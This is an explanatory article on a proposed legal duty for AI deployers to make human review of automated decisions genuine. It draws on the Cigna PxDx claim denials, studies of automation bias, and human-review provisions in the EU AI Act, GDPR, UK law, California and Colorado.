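# A legal duty on AI deployers to build genuine human-AI collaboration

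## What the duty is and why it was proposed

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people often keep a person in the process to check the system's output and overrule it when it is wrong. Several laws require this. The proposed duty to build genuine human-AI collaboration would also require the organisation to give that person a real ability to judge the output. An organisation that failed to do so, and caused harm as a result, would have to pay compensation under the law of negligence, which covers harm done through carelessness. Nanda Min Htin proposed the duty in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article from early 2026. No court or legislature has adopted the duty under that name.

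The American health insurer Cigna ran the kind of check that the duty would penalise. In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D. In a letter signed by one of its medical directors, Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not medically necessary. According to ProPublica, which reviewed internal records with The Capitol Forum, the same director rejected about 60,000 claims in one month. An algorithm called PxDx flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An outside reviewer eventually found van Terheyden's test justified, and Cigna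 paid, but the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

PxDx is a matching list, not a learning system. If a neural network had produced the denials, the doctors would have been no better able to judge them, and probably less able.

Patients sued Cigna over the denials. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California took most of their allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, so it did not decide whether the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. The court did find that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs never went through PxDx. Courthouse News reported that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition could go ahead, given Cigna's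 own requirement that a human doctor evaluate medical need. The patients did not plead negligence, relying instead on the wording of their insurance plans and on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician to deny claims on grounds of medical need. It is an open question whether ordinary negligence law covers a sham review when a person has neither to rely on, and Htin argues that it should.

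In the proposal's terms, Cigna was the deployer, the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. It was also the developer, because it had built PxDx. The two roles usually belong to separate organisations, as when a hospital or bank deploys a system that a software company developed. The medical directors were the reviewers, the people the deployer assigns to check the system, decide with it or overrule it.

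### Htin's three pillars

Htin, a lawyer specialising in privacy and AI governance, published the article in JOLT Digest, which the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology (2026) describes as its online companion for coverage and commentary. The article is undated, but *Why Companies Lose AI Liability Cases* (Whatcott, 2026) places it in February 2026. It is a short commentary with no original research, so its weight depends on its reasoning and on the studies it cites, at least one of which it summarises loosely.

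Htin objects that statutes such as the European Union's AI Act require a human overseer but assume that the person is capable of the job. The proposed remedy has three pillars. Under the first, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without human-systems integration, an engineering discipline that treats people, tasks, training and technology as parts of one design. Under the second, if an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard, such as the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the third, developers would have to repair flaws discovered after release, and deployers would have to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would eventually provide figures on how often such systems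 fail.

### Why a person in the loop may miss the error

Htin relies on two findings about people who supervise machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to notice problems as they passively watch a system that usually works.

On automation bias, Htin cites *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), which reports an experiment Paul Robinette led at Georgia Tech. Each of 26 participants first followed a guide robot to a conference room. For half of them, the robot took an obviously roundabout route. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed the robot.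 "We didn't expect 100 percent of people would," Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Several participants said afterwards that they were impressed by the robot's illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT".

Htin overstates the result, writing that the robot had previously malfunctioned and that every participant followed it towards a blocked exit. Only half had seen the robot perform poorly, and in the main experiment it pointed to another exit that was not blocked. The researchers tested a robot that pointed into a dark room, but in a separate exploratory study. The sample was also small, and the participants had no strong reason to think that the back exit was dangerous. The later *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), to which Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner contributed, describes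 a simulation in which people could follow a robot or join a crowd running towards a different exit. Most joined the crowd. People seem to defer to a machine more readily when they see nothing else to follow.

Studies of clinicians come closer to the reviewer's situation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans; automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports a trial from November 2026 in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. This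 was a laboratory task on a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training, but they had relevant knowledge and were judging the same thing as the system.

None of this demonstrates vigilance decrement. Robinette's participants, for instance, met the robot only minutes before the alarm and did not have to monitor it for long. For vigilance decrement, Htin turns to the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, malfunctioned, and on Htin's account the pilots had grown so used to its reliability that they did not watch the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover the aircraft. A single crash cannot separate the effects of inattention from those of poor preparation, and Htin later uses the same crash to illustrate missing training. The legal difficulty does not depend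 on this crash, though. If a law relies on a reviewer to step in when the system fails, the reviewer must act just when a long run of successes has left them least ready.

Neither tendency is needed to explain what happened at Cigna. Even an alert, sceptical doctor would have caught almost nothing with 1.2 seconds and no patient file. The company also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. A duty that treated the problem as purely psychological would not address the lack of time and information or the scorecards.

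### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which headlines blamed on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generators, and the substitute gauge misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

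Htin applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Without claiming that the driver behaved well, Htin argues that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform sets the reviewer up to fail and then be held responsible. A duty on the deployer would move legal attention to the organisation that designed the task.

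### Negligence and the Hand formula

A claimant in negligence has to establish four elements:

1. **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
2. **Breach:** the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable person or organisation would have done in the same position.
3. **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
4. **Damage:** the harm is of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

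Htin's first pillar mostly concerns breach. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024), the claimant must prove breach, and the standard of care depends on factors such as the size of the risk, the gravity of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. There is no exemption for AI. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) points out that most AI tools assist human decisions rather than act alone, and that people often use them in fields where negligence law already applies, such as medicine and driving.

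American courts sometimes express the test for breach as a comparison, which takes its name from Judge Learned Hand and the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. In words: failing to take a precaution is careless when the precaution would have cost less than the harm it would, on average, have prevented. The short form assumes that the precaution removes the risk entirely. When it only lowers the probability, the fair comparison is between B and the reduction in P multiplied by L. This matters for human review, which never catches everything.

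Htin's difficulty is with B. Suppose that a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours in patterns of pixels that no clinician can see. Checking its output by eye is then beyond the clinician's senses. B "effectively approaches infinity", in Htin's phrase, and on the formula nobody was careless in failing to do it. Htin's solution is to change which precaution the court prices. Instead of asking how much vigilance a person could have summoned, the court would look at the cost of designing the review properly, which is finite and leaves documents behind. (Htin also prefers negligence to strict liability, under which a defendant pays without being at fault.)

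The move is sensible, but Htin overstates what it achieves. Htin claims that if a deployer skips the design steps to save money and harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". It will not be, because the fact that harm occurred does not establish how probable it was beforehand, and the omitted step must have been capable of preventing it. In the tumour example, there may be no interface that helps, and the reasonable course may be to stop counting the clinician as a safeguard. Htin partly accepts this, since the second pillar starts from cases where the reviewer cannot close the gap.

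### What the first pillar demands

Human-systems integration is a broad discipline, and Htin relies on existing guides to say what it involves. The main one is the Partnership on AI's Human-AI Collaboration Framework, a list of 36 questions for designers and deployers, such as "How much agency does the human have?" A deployer could answer all 36 and still run a bad review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, offers a better standard. It likewise calls for designing human, technical and organisational factors together, but it counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less frequent and less severe.

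Htin then makes three more specific demands. The first is friction, meaning steps that slow the decision down and make the reviewer do some of the thinking. A judge might have to enter reasons for a sentence before seeing the computer's risk score, and if the two diverged, the system would prompt the judge to reconcile them. In the heart-sound trial, however, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer scored 52% in the final block, when the AI was always wrong, while those who saw its answer first scored 65%. Htin suggests that courts treat a high-stakes system as defective for lacking friction when its operators grow complacent. One laboratory result does not rule out friction, but it makes this suggestion hard to accept unless someone has shown that the friction in question works.

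Reviewers would also get aids to judgement, which Htin calls "cognitive handrails". A bank's loan system, for example, would have to warn the loan officer when an application fell outside the range of cases the model was trained on, and display a saliency map, a picture of which data most influenced the output. Htin would treat using an opaque system without such aids in a high-stakes setting as a breach in itself.

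Operators usually learn how a system behaves when it works, and Htin's remaining demand is that they also practise handling its errors, as pilots might drill on the uneven engine thrust that preceded the Sriwijaya crash. A hospital would have to run simulations in which its diagnostic AI invents a finding or shows bias. Htin cites American railway regulation as already requiring training on the limits of automated train control.

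Htin does not discuss reviewers' time and authority under a separate heading. Htin condemns "warm body" roles, in which the operator has no influence, but does not answer the two questions that mattered most at Cigna: how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour, and what should happen to a reviewer who disagrees often.

### A proposal, not yet law

Htin often uses the present tense to describe the law he or she proposes, writing for example that an opaque system without aids "constitutes a breach of duty". Corporate Compliance Insights lists meaningful human oversight and user training among the duties that plaintiffs may allege in early AI complaints, and adds that the courts must decide whether any such duty exists. English law is no more settled. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement, negligence will probably be the main framework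 where no contract allocates liability, and the duties will depend heavily on the facts. Judges could therefore develop something like the first pillar case by case, without a statute. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, favours developing negligence law gradually in this way for large AI models generally.

Legislators have enacted parts of the duty under other names. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, though most of those obligations will not apply until December 2027. The European Commission withdrew a companion directive on civil liability for AI in February 2025 and has proposed no successor. Colorado comes closer to testing whether human review was real. Under rules its attorney general adopted in November 2026, the state presumes that an AI score influenced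 a hiring decision if the employer looked at the score (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree.

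## Which existing laws already require parts of it

Five sets of rules apply most directly to human review of automated decisions: the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the articles that replaced Article 22 in the UK in February 2026, and rules that take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. The AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to appoint a capable reviewer. The GDPR, its UK counterpart and California's rules restrict decisions made without a genuine reviewer, so a deployer that has one can avoid much of what they require. Colorado's rules let a person ask for human review after an adverse decision.

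A company that uses AI to rank job applicants and has a recruiter pick whom to interview could fall under all five laws if it hires in Dublin, London, Denver and Los Angeles. For each law, the company has to establish whether the law covers the decision, whether the recruiter's involvement changes how the law classifies the decision, what the recruiter must have, and when the obligations begin.

### Which decisions the laws cover

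The AI Act covers deployers in the EU and those elsewhere whose system produces output for use in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Many of these serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The list includes filtering job applications, so it covers the ranking tool. The remaining high-risk systems are in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

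The EU AI Act's high-risk rules would probably not apply to Cigna's PxDx. The act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, which a matching list does not do. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims.

Colorado's definition is much wider. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines automated decision-making technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The technology does not have to learn or infer anything. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services.

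PxDx fits that description, but the act's exemptions exclude it. Most of the act does not apply to organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which covers health insurers as well as hospitals. The act also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms, and it exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. A Colorado patient would therefore have no right under this act to a review of an insurer's batch denials or a hospital tumour detector's results, the kinds of case that best illustrate the proposed duty. The exemptions for HIPAA organisations and insurers do not cover their employment decisions, so the act treats a hospital that ranks job applicants like any other employer.

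California's rules form part of its consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses that the law covers. A business is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, puts at roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. The rules cover the provision or denial of financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance. Colorado's act has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits.

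Article 22 of the GDPR applies across sectors when an organisation uses personal data to make a decision that has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The UK kept this threshold when it rewrote the article.

### Whether a reviewer changes the legal category

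The European Commission took the position in draft guidance in May 2026 that human involvement does not by itself remove a system's high-risk status under the AI Act, so adding a recruiter does not take the ranking tool out of that class. The act does exempt some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. That exemption depends on what the system does, and it is never available for a system that profiles people, which includes a tool that scores applicants on their likely performance.

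Under the GDPR, the recruiter's involvement can determine whether Article 22 applies, because the article concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must do more than make a token gesture, such as clicking a button, must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice has since extended the article to some scores that one organisation produces and another relies on.

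Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The article gives no other guidance on what "meaningful" means, but Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what does and does not qualify.

California defines the involvement it has in mind. A system counts as automated decision-making technology there only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises the test, human involvement requires a reviewer who:

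- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information; and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These rules do not apply to the ranking tool if the recruiter meets all three conditions. A recruiter who simply invites the ten highest-ranked applicants fails the second condition, which concerns what the reviewer actually does, so the rules still apply however senior the recruiter is.

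Colorado's act covers a decision only if the AI output "materially influences" it, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the act has no general exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. It suggests that a deployer might still argue that the output had no material influence if a reviewer examined every output alongside the relevant inputs and exercised independent judgement.

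That argument has to overcome the attorney general's presumption that a score the employer looked at influenced the decision. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the presumption arose in the October 2026 draft only if the output was also consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. The draft let a deployer rebut the presumption with evidence of the recruiter's own review or by showing that the tool merely applied a fixed cut-off consistently.

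Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool still triggers the presumption. Crenshaw is right that agreement proves very little. But a presumption only settles who must produce the evidence, and the employer is far better placed than the applicant to record what the recruiter read before deciding. The harder problem is that a recruiter who has already seen the ranking may not know how much it influenced the decision.

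### What the reviewer must have

The AI Act divides the work between developer and deployer. Article 14 governs the system's design. Under Article 14(4), the developer must supply the system in such a way that reviewers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
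- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Most of these are abilities that a deployer can check before putting the system into use. Automation bias is the exception, because a warning on the screen might make a recruiter "aware" of it without changing the recruiter's choices. Few physicians in the heart-sound trial remarked on the AI's decline, and Article 14(4) doesn't specify how many reviewers a developer should expect to notice such a decline.

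Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This partly answers Htin's complaint that the act takes the overseer's ability for granted, because a deployer that appoints an untrained recruiter with no power to depart from the ranking breaches the article. (Article 4 deals separately with staff's general AI literacy.) But Article 26(2) sets no measure of what is "necessary". Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the oversight measures that the developer has specified. The employer therefore decides how many applications the recruiter handles in a day, and what else the recruiter has to do, unless those measures or some other law settle the point.

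The act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Colorado's statute says more about the review itself. Meaningful human review is review by someone whom the deployer has designated and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The Colorado General Assembly attached four further conditions:

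1. **Evidence:** the reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence. In a hiring case that would presumably mean the application and references, since the ranking is only a product of them.
2. **Training:** the reviewer is trained to conduct the review.
3. **Independent judgement:** the reviewer "does not default to the system output".
4. **Information about the system:** the reviewer can find out the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors, without access to source code or other trade secrets.

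The last condition depends on the developer, which must tell the deployer about known limitations and, where applicable, provide instructions for human review. The third condition is the most demanding and the hardest to prove. A reviewer who upholds 99 decisions in 100 may be deferring to the machine or may be checking a machine that is usually right, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

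All this applies only when someone who has suffered an adverse outcome asks for a review, and then only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer in Denver need not involve a recruiter in the original decision. The statute does not define commercial reasonableness. In August 2026 the attorney general's department proposed weighing factors including the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost of the review, the deployer's capacity and the supply of qualified reviewers (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). The deployer would have to show with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

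These factors resemble those in the Hand formula, except that Colorado's test concerns whether to re-examine a decision already made.

#### The August draft on reviewers

The August draft went well beyond the statutory definition and came closer than any other text from these governments to specifying what a reviewer needs. Where feasible, the reviewer would not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who worked under them. Senior management could not influence the result, and the deployer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Training would cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the system considers, and enough of the subject to recognise when more evidence would help. The deployer would have to answer within 45 days and give reasons specific to the evidence. It would also have to record the reviewer's identity, training and authority, the evidence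 available, a written justification and timestamps.

Timestamps would have exposed a review lasting 1.2 seconds. If Colorado's act had applied to Cigna, its ban on steering would also have raised questions about the company's monthly scorecards.

Two parts of the draft fit the proposed duty badly. First, it provided that automated technology "may not assist" in the review, so a reviewer could not use a second system to find inconsistencies in a long file. This protects the reviewer from anchoring on another machine's answer, but it also prevents the collaboration the duty would require. Second, one of the draft's own examples accepted a cursory review. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a human review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but need not examine the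 underlying evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which makes considering the available primary evidence part of the definition.

The department revised the draft in October, and the attorney general adopted final rules in November. The August text is therefore useful for identifying points to check in the final version, but it is not a statement of the law. Both sides were still pressing for changes at the October hearing stage. Crenshaw argued that the section on human review remained more prescriptive than the statute, which in the Chamber's view requires only a trained person with authority to override. That summary omits the conditions on evidence, information and deference to the output. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

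#### Review under the privacy laws

Article 22 of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the deployer relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article does not describe the person who intervenes, but its guidelines require someone with the authority and capability to change the decision, who assesses all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

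The UK now permits most solely automated decisions if the safeguards in Article 22C are in place: the person affected must be given information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data such as health information. So an employer in London may rely on the ranking alone in some cases where one in Dublin may not, but it must still be able to have a capable person intervene when a rejected applicant objects.

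The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gave its fullest account of a reviewer's role in its AI guidance for the old Article 22. Under that guidance, reviewers should actively check a recommendation and not apply it routinely. They should have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and should weigh it with all the available input data and other relevant factors. The regulator has been revising its guidance for the new articles, and a deployer should treat any version still marked as a draft as provisional.

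When a system does replace human judgement, California lets the business choose whether to offer people an opt-out in favour of another process or an appeal to a reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business need not offer either if it uses the system solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer in Los Angeles may therefore have to give applicants notice and access to information but not a human appeal.

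### When the obligations begin and who enforces them

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and the UK's new articles since February 2026. California's rules begin on 1 January 2027, and Colorado's act covers decisions made on or after that date. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed its duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 26 will therefore not govern the clinician who checks an EU hospital's diagnostic device until August 2028, although negligence law already applies to both the hospital and the clinician.

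A lawsuit has created some doubt about when Colorado's new act takes effect. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended as a result, but the suit was aimed at the 2024 law that the new act replaces. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. In late October the Chamber of Commerce was still asking for another twelve months to comply, which it would have had less reason to do if its members could count on a suspension, so planning for January is safer.

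Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act, and a breach is a deceptive trade practice under state consumer law. Until 2030, a deployer normally gets notice and 60 days to put things right if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, but not if it has broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. The department has also said, according to Crenshaw, that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations come into compliance. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the act. He or she keeps any claim that existing law provides, and compliance with the act is no defence to it. (The act's rules on dividing fault between developer and deployer concern discrimination claims.)

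Colorado came closer to the proposed duty in its 2024 law, which required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed that law and then repealed it before it took effect. According to Davis Polk, the replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The old duty was limited to discrimination, and the attorney general would have enforced it, so it would not have given Htin's claimant a case in negligence. But it would have required deployers to take care over the whole system, whereas the new act mainly requires them to give notices, keep records and respond to complaints.

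The GDPR is the strongest of these laws on compensation. If a deployer's review is a sham, the decision counts as solely automated. A deployer that ignored Article 22 because it relied on that review has probably broken the article, and anyone who suffers damage as a result can claim compensation. The UK version works much the same way. Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. People affected by many Annex III decisions can demand an explanation, but the act itself gives them no claim for damages. California leaves enforcement of its rules to the state's privacy agency and attorney general.

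### What none of the laws requires

The table compares what each law provides. Most of the detail in the GDPR column comes from regulators' guidance, and the table separates Colorado's statute from the August draft.

| | EU AI Act | GDPR and UK GDPR | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Necessary authority; ability to override the output or stop the system | Authority to change the decision (guidance) | Authority to make or change the decision | Authority to approve, modify or override; draft adds protection from steering and retaliation |
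| **Training** | Necessary competence and training | Competence (guidance) | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Training to conduct the review; draft lists topics |
| **Information** | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | All relevant data (guidance) | The output and other relevant information | Primary evidence, plus the system's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors |
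| **Time** | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum; draft requires timestamps and a reply within 45 days |
| **Independence** | Two people for remote biometric matches | More than a token gesture (guidance) | Reviewer's own analysis | No defaulting to the output; draft adds a separate reviewer where feasible |
| **Remedy** | Fines; explanation of many Annex III decisions | Human intervention, right to contest, compensation, fines | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions; state enforcement | Review on request if commercially reasonable; attorney general only |

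The most obvious omission is that none of the five sets a minimum time per case or a maximum daily workload. A regulator would not need a time limit to deal with a process like Cigna's, if the law covered it, because Cigna's doctors would have failed any of the tests that require a reviewer to consider evidence. The omission matters more for a recruiter who has two minutes to review a complete application. That might be enough for a junior post and far too little for a senior one, and the employer has no figure to comply with.

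Nor does any of them make the deployer rehearse the system's failures with its reviewers, as Htin's third demand would. "Necessary training" could include such practice, and a regulator might one day decide that it must, but an employer could also read it as a course on where to click. (The EU's Platform Work Directive adds protections for reviewers at companies that manage workers through apps.)

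The laws also set almost no rules about the order in which people and AI do the work. The AI Act makes the developer chiefly responsible for designing oversight, but the developer may never see the recruiter's screen, where four other programs are open. A deployer can satisfy California's definition whether its recruiter reads the application before or after the ranking. Requiring Htin's friction and warnings about unfamiliar cases would go further than any of these laws, at least for deployers.

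Finally, a deployer can comply with all five without measuring whether its reviewers catch errors. The AI Act requires it to monitor the system, and Colorado's draft would require it to record each review, but neither requires it to calculate a catch rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The August draft did treat a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful, but that would include cases where the reviewer wrongly reversed a sound decision.

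## Deciding what the human is there to do

A catch rate is worth measuring only if the deployer wants its reviewers to catch errors. An insurer, for example, might employ a doctor to correct wrong denials, to explain denials to patients, or only to sign the letters. A doctor who corrects denials needs the patient's file and the authority to pay the claim, but one who only signs letters needs neither. The deployer therefore has to decide what its reviewers are for before it designs their screen or training course.

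Lawmakers seldom decide for deployers what the human is there to do, according to *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A legislator sees that algorithms handle unusual cases badly and people handle them well, and adds a person without considering how the person and the machine will affect each other. The resulting system can be as slow as a person and as inflexible as an algorithm.

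### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine reasons for wanting a person involved. They do not present the list as complete, and one person can serve several of these purposes at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrective** | Make the outcome more accurate | A caseworker checks an algorithm's accusation of benefit fraud |
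| **Resilience** | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot starts a nosedive |
| **Justificatory** | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains why a prisoner will not get parole |
| **Dignitary** | Show respect for the person affected | A judge, not a program, passes sentence |
| **Accountability** | Answer for the outcome | A physician makes the final decision after reading a program's advice |
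| **Stand-in** | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | An employee signs a form that nobody reads |
| **Friction** | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each automated trade |
| **Warm body** | Keep a job | A driver stays in the cab of a self-driving lorry |
| **Interface** | Link the system to the people who use it | A tax adviser enters a client's figures and explains the result |

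The corrective role comes in three forms. In error correction, the reviewer fixes outputs that are factually wrong. In situational correction, the reviewer adjusts an output that would be right for most people but not for this one. For example, a program may estimate the risk of an operation as if a blood transfusion were available, when the surgeon knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse it. In bias correction, the reviewer counteracts a pattern that treats a group unfairly, such as when a face recognition system misidentifies Black women more often than white men.

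The paper's cautionary example about error correction comes from Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and, if they did not answer a questionnaire, to start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The gap is not a reliable measure of what the reviewers contributed, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. But the 44% error rate suggests that adding a reviewer without changing the rest of the process is not enough.

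Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to see how the machine reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, only has to be present. The tests of authority and information in the AI Act and Colorado's statute make most sense for a reviewer who corrects errors, though neither law is written in those terms. Crootof and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, had to infer from its stated aims that the human's role was meant to combine correction and dignity.

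Htin borrows this taxonomy but changes two of its terms. Htin uses "warm body" for an operator with no influence, whereas Crootof and colleagues use it for someone whose job the rule protects, who may have plenty of influence. An operator with no influence is closer to a stand-in or a liability sponge. Htin also uses "friction" for tasks that make the reviewer think harder, while Crootof and colleagues use it for human slowness, which can be useful. A court that took its definitions from one article and its examples from the other would get confused.

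The original meaning of "warm body", a human kept in the process to preserve jobs, is worth keeping because deployers and professionals often present that role as a corrective one. Professionals who fear for their jobs have every reason to say that patients or clients need them as a safeguard, and they may be right. But a better algorithm is an alternative to a human reviewer only if the aim is accuracy rather than preserving jobs. A deployer that admits which aim it has in mind can at least argue for the reviewer on the relevant grounds.

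On ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors were mostly stand-ins: the rules called for a physician, and a physician signed.

### Choosing with the Partnership on AI's questions

The 36 questions that Htin recommends come from the Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019), the work of about 30 people from technology companies, universities and civil society. The questions fall into four groups: the nature of the collaboration, the situation, the AI system and the people. The framework does not prescribe right answers and, according to its introduction, two people may answer differently about the same system.

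The questions predate the nine roles, but several help rule roles out. For the employer whose AI tool ranks job applicants, one relevant question is whether the AI or the human contributes more to the decision. If the tool ranks 500 applications and the recruiter opens the top ten, the tool has in practice decided the other 490, and the recruiter cannot correct mistakes among them. Another is whether the system often produces false positives or false negatives. If its typical mistake is to rank good applicants too low, a corrective reviewer has to read from the bottom of the list, where recruiters rarely look.

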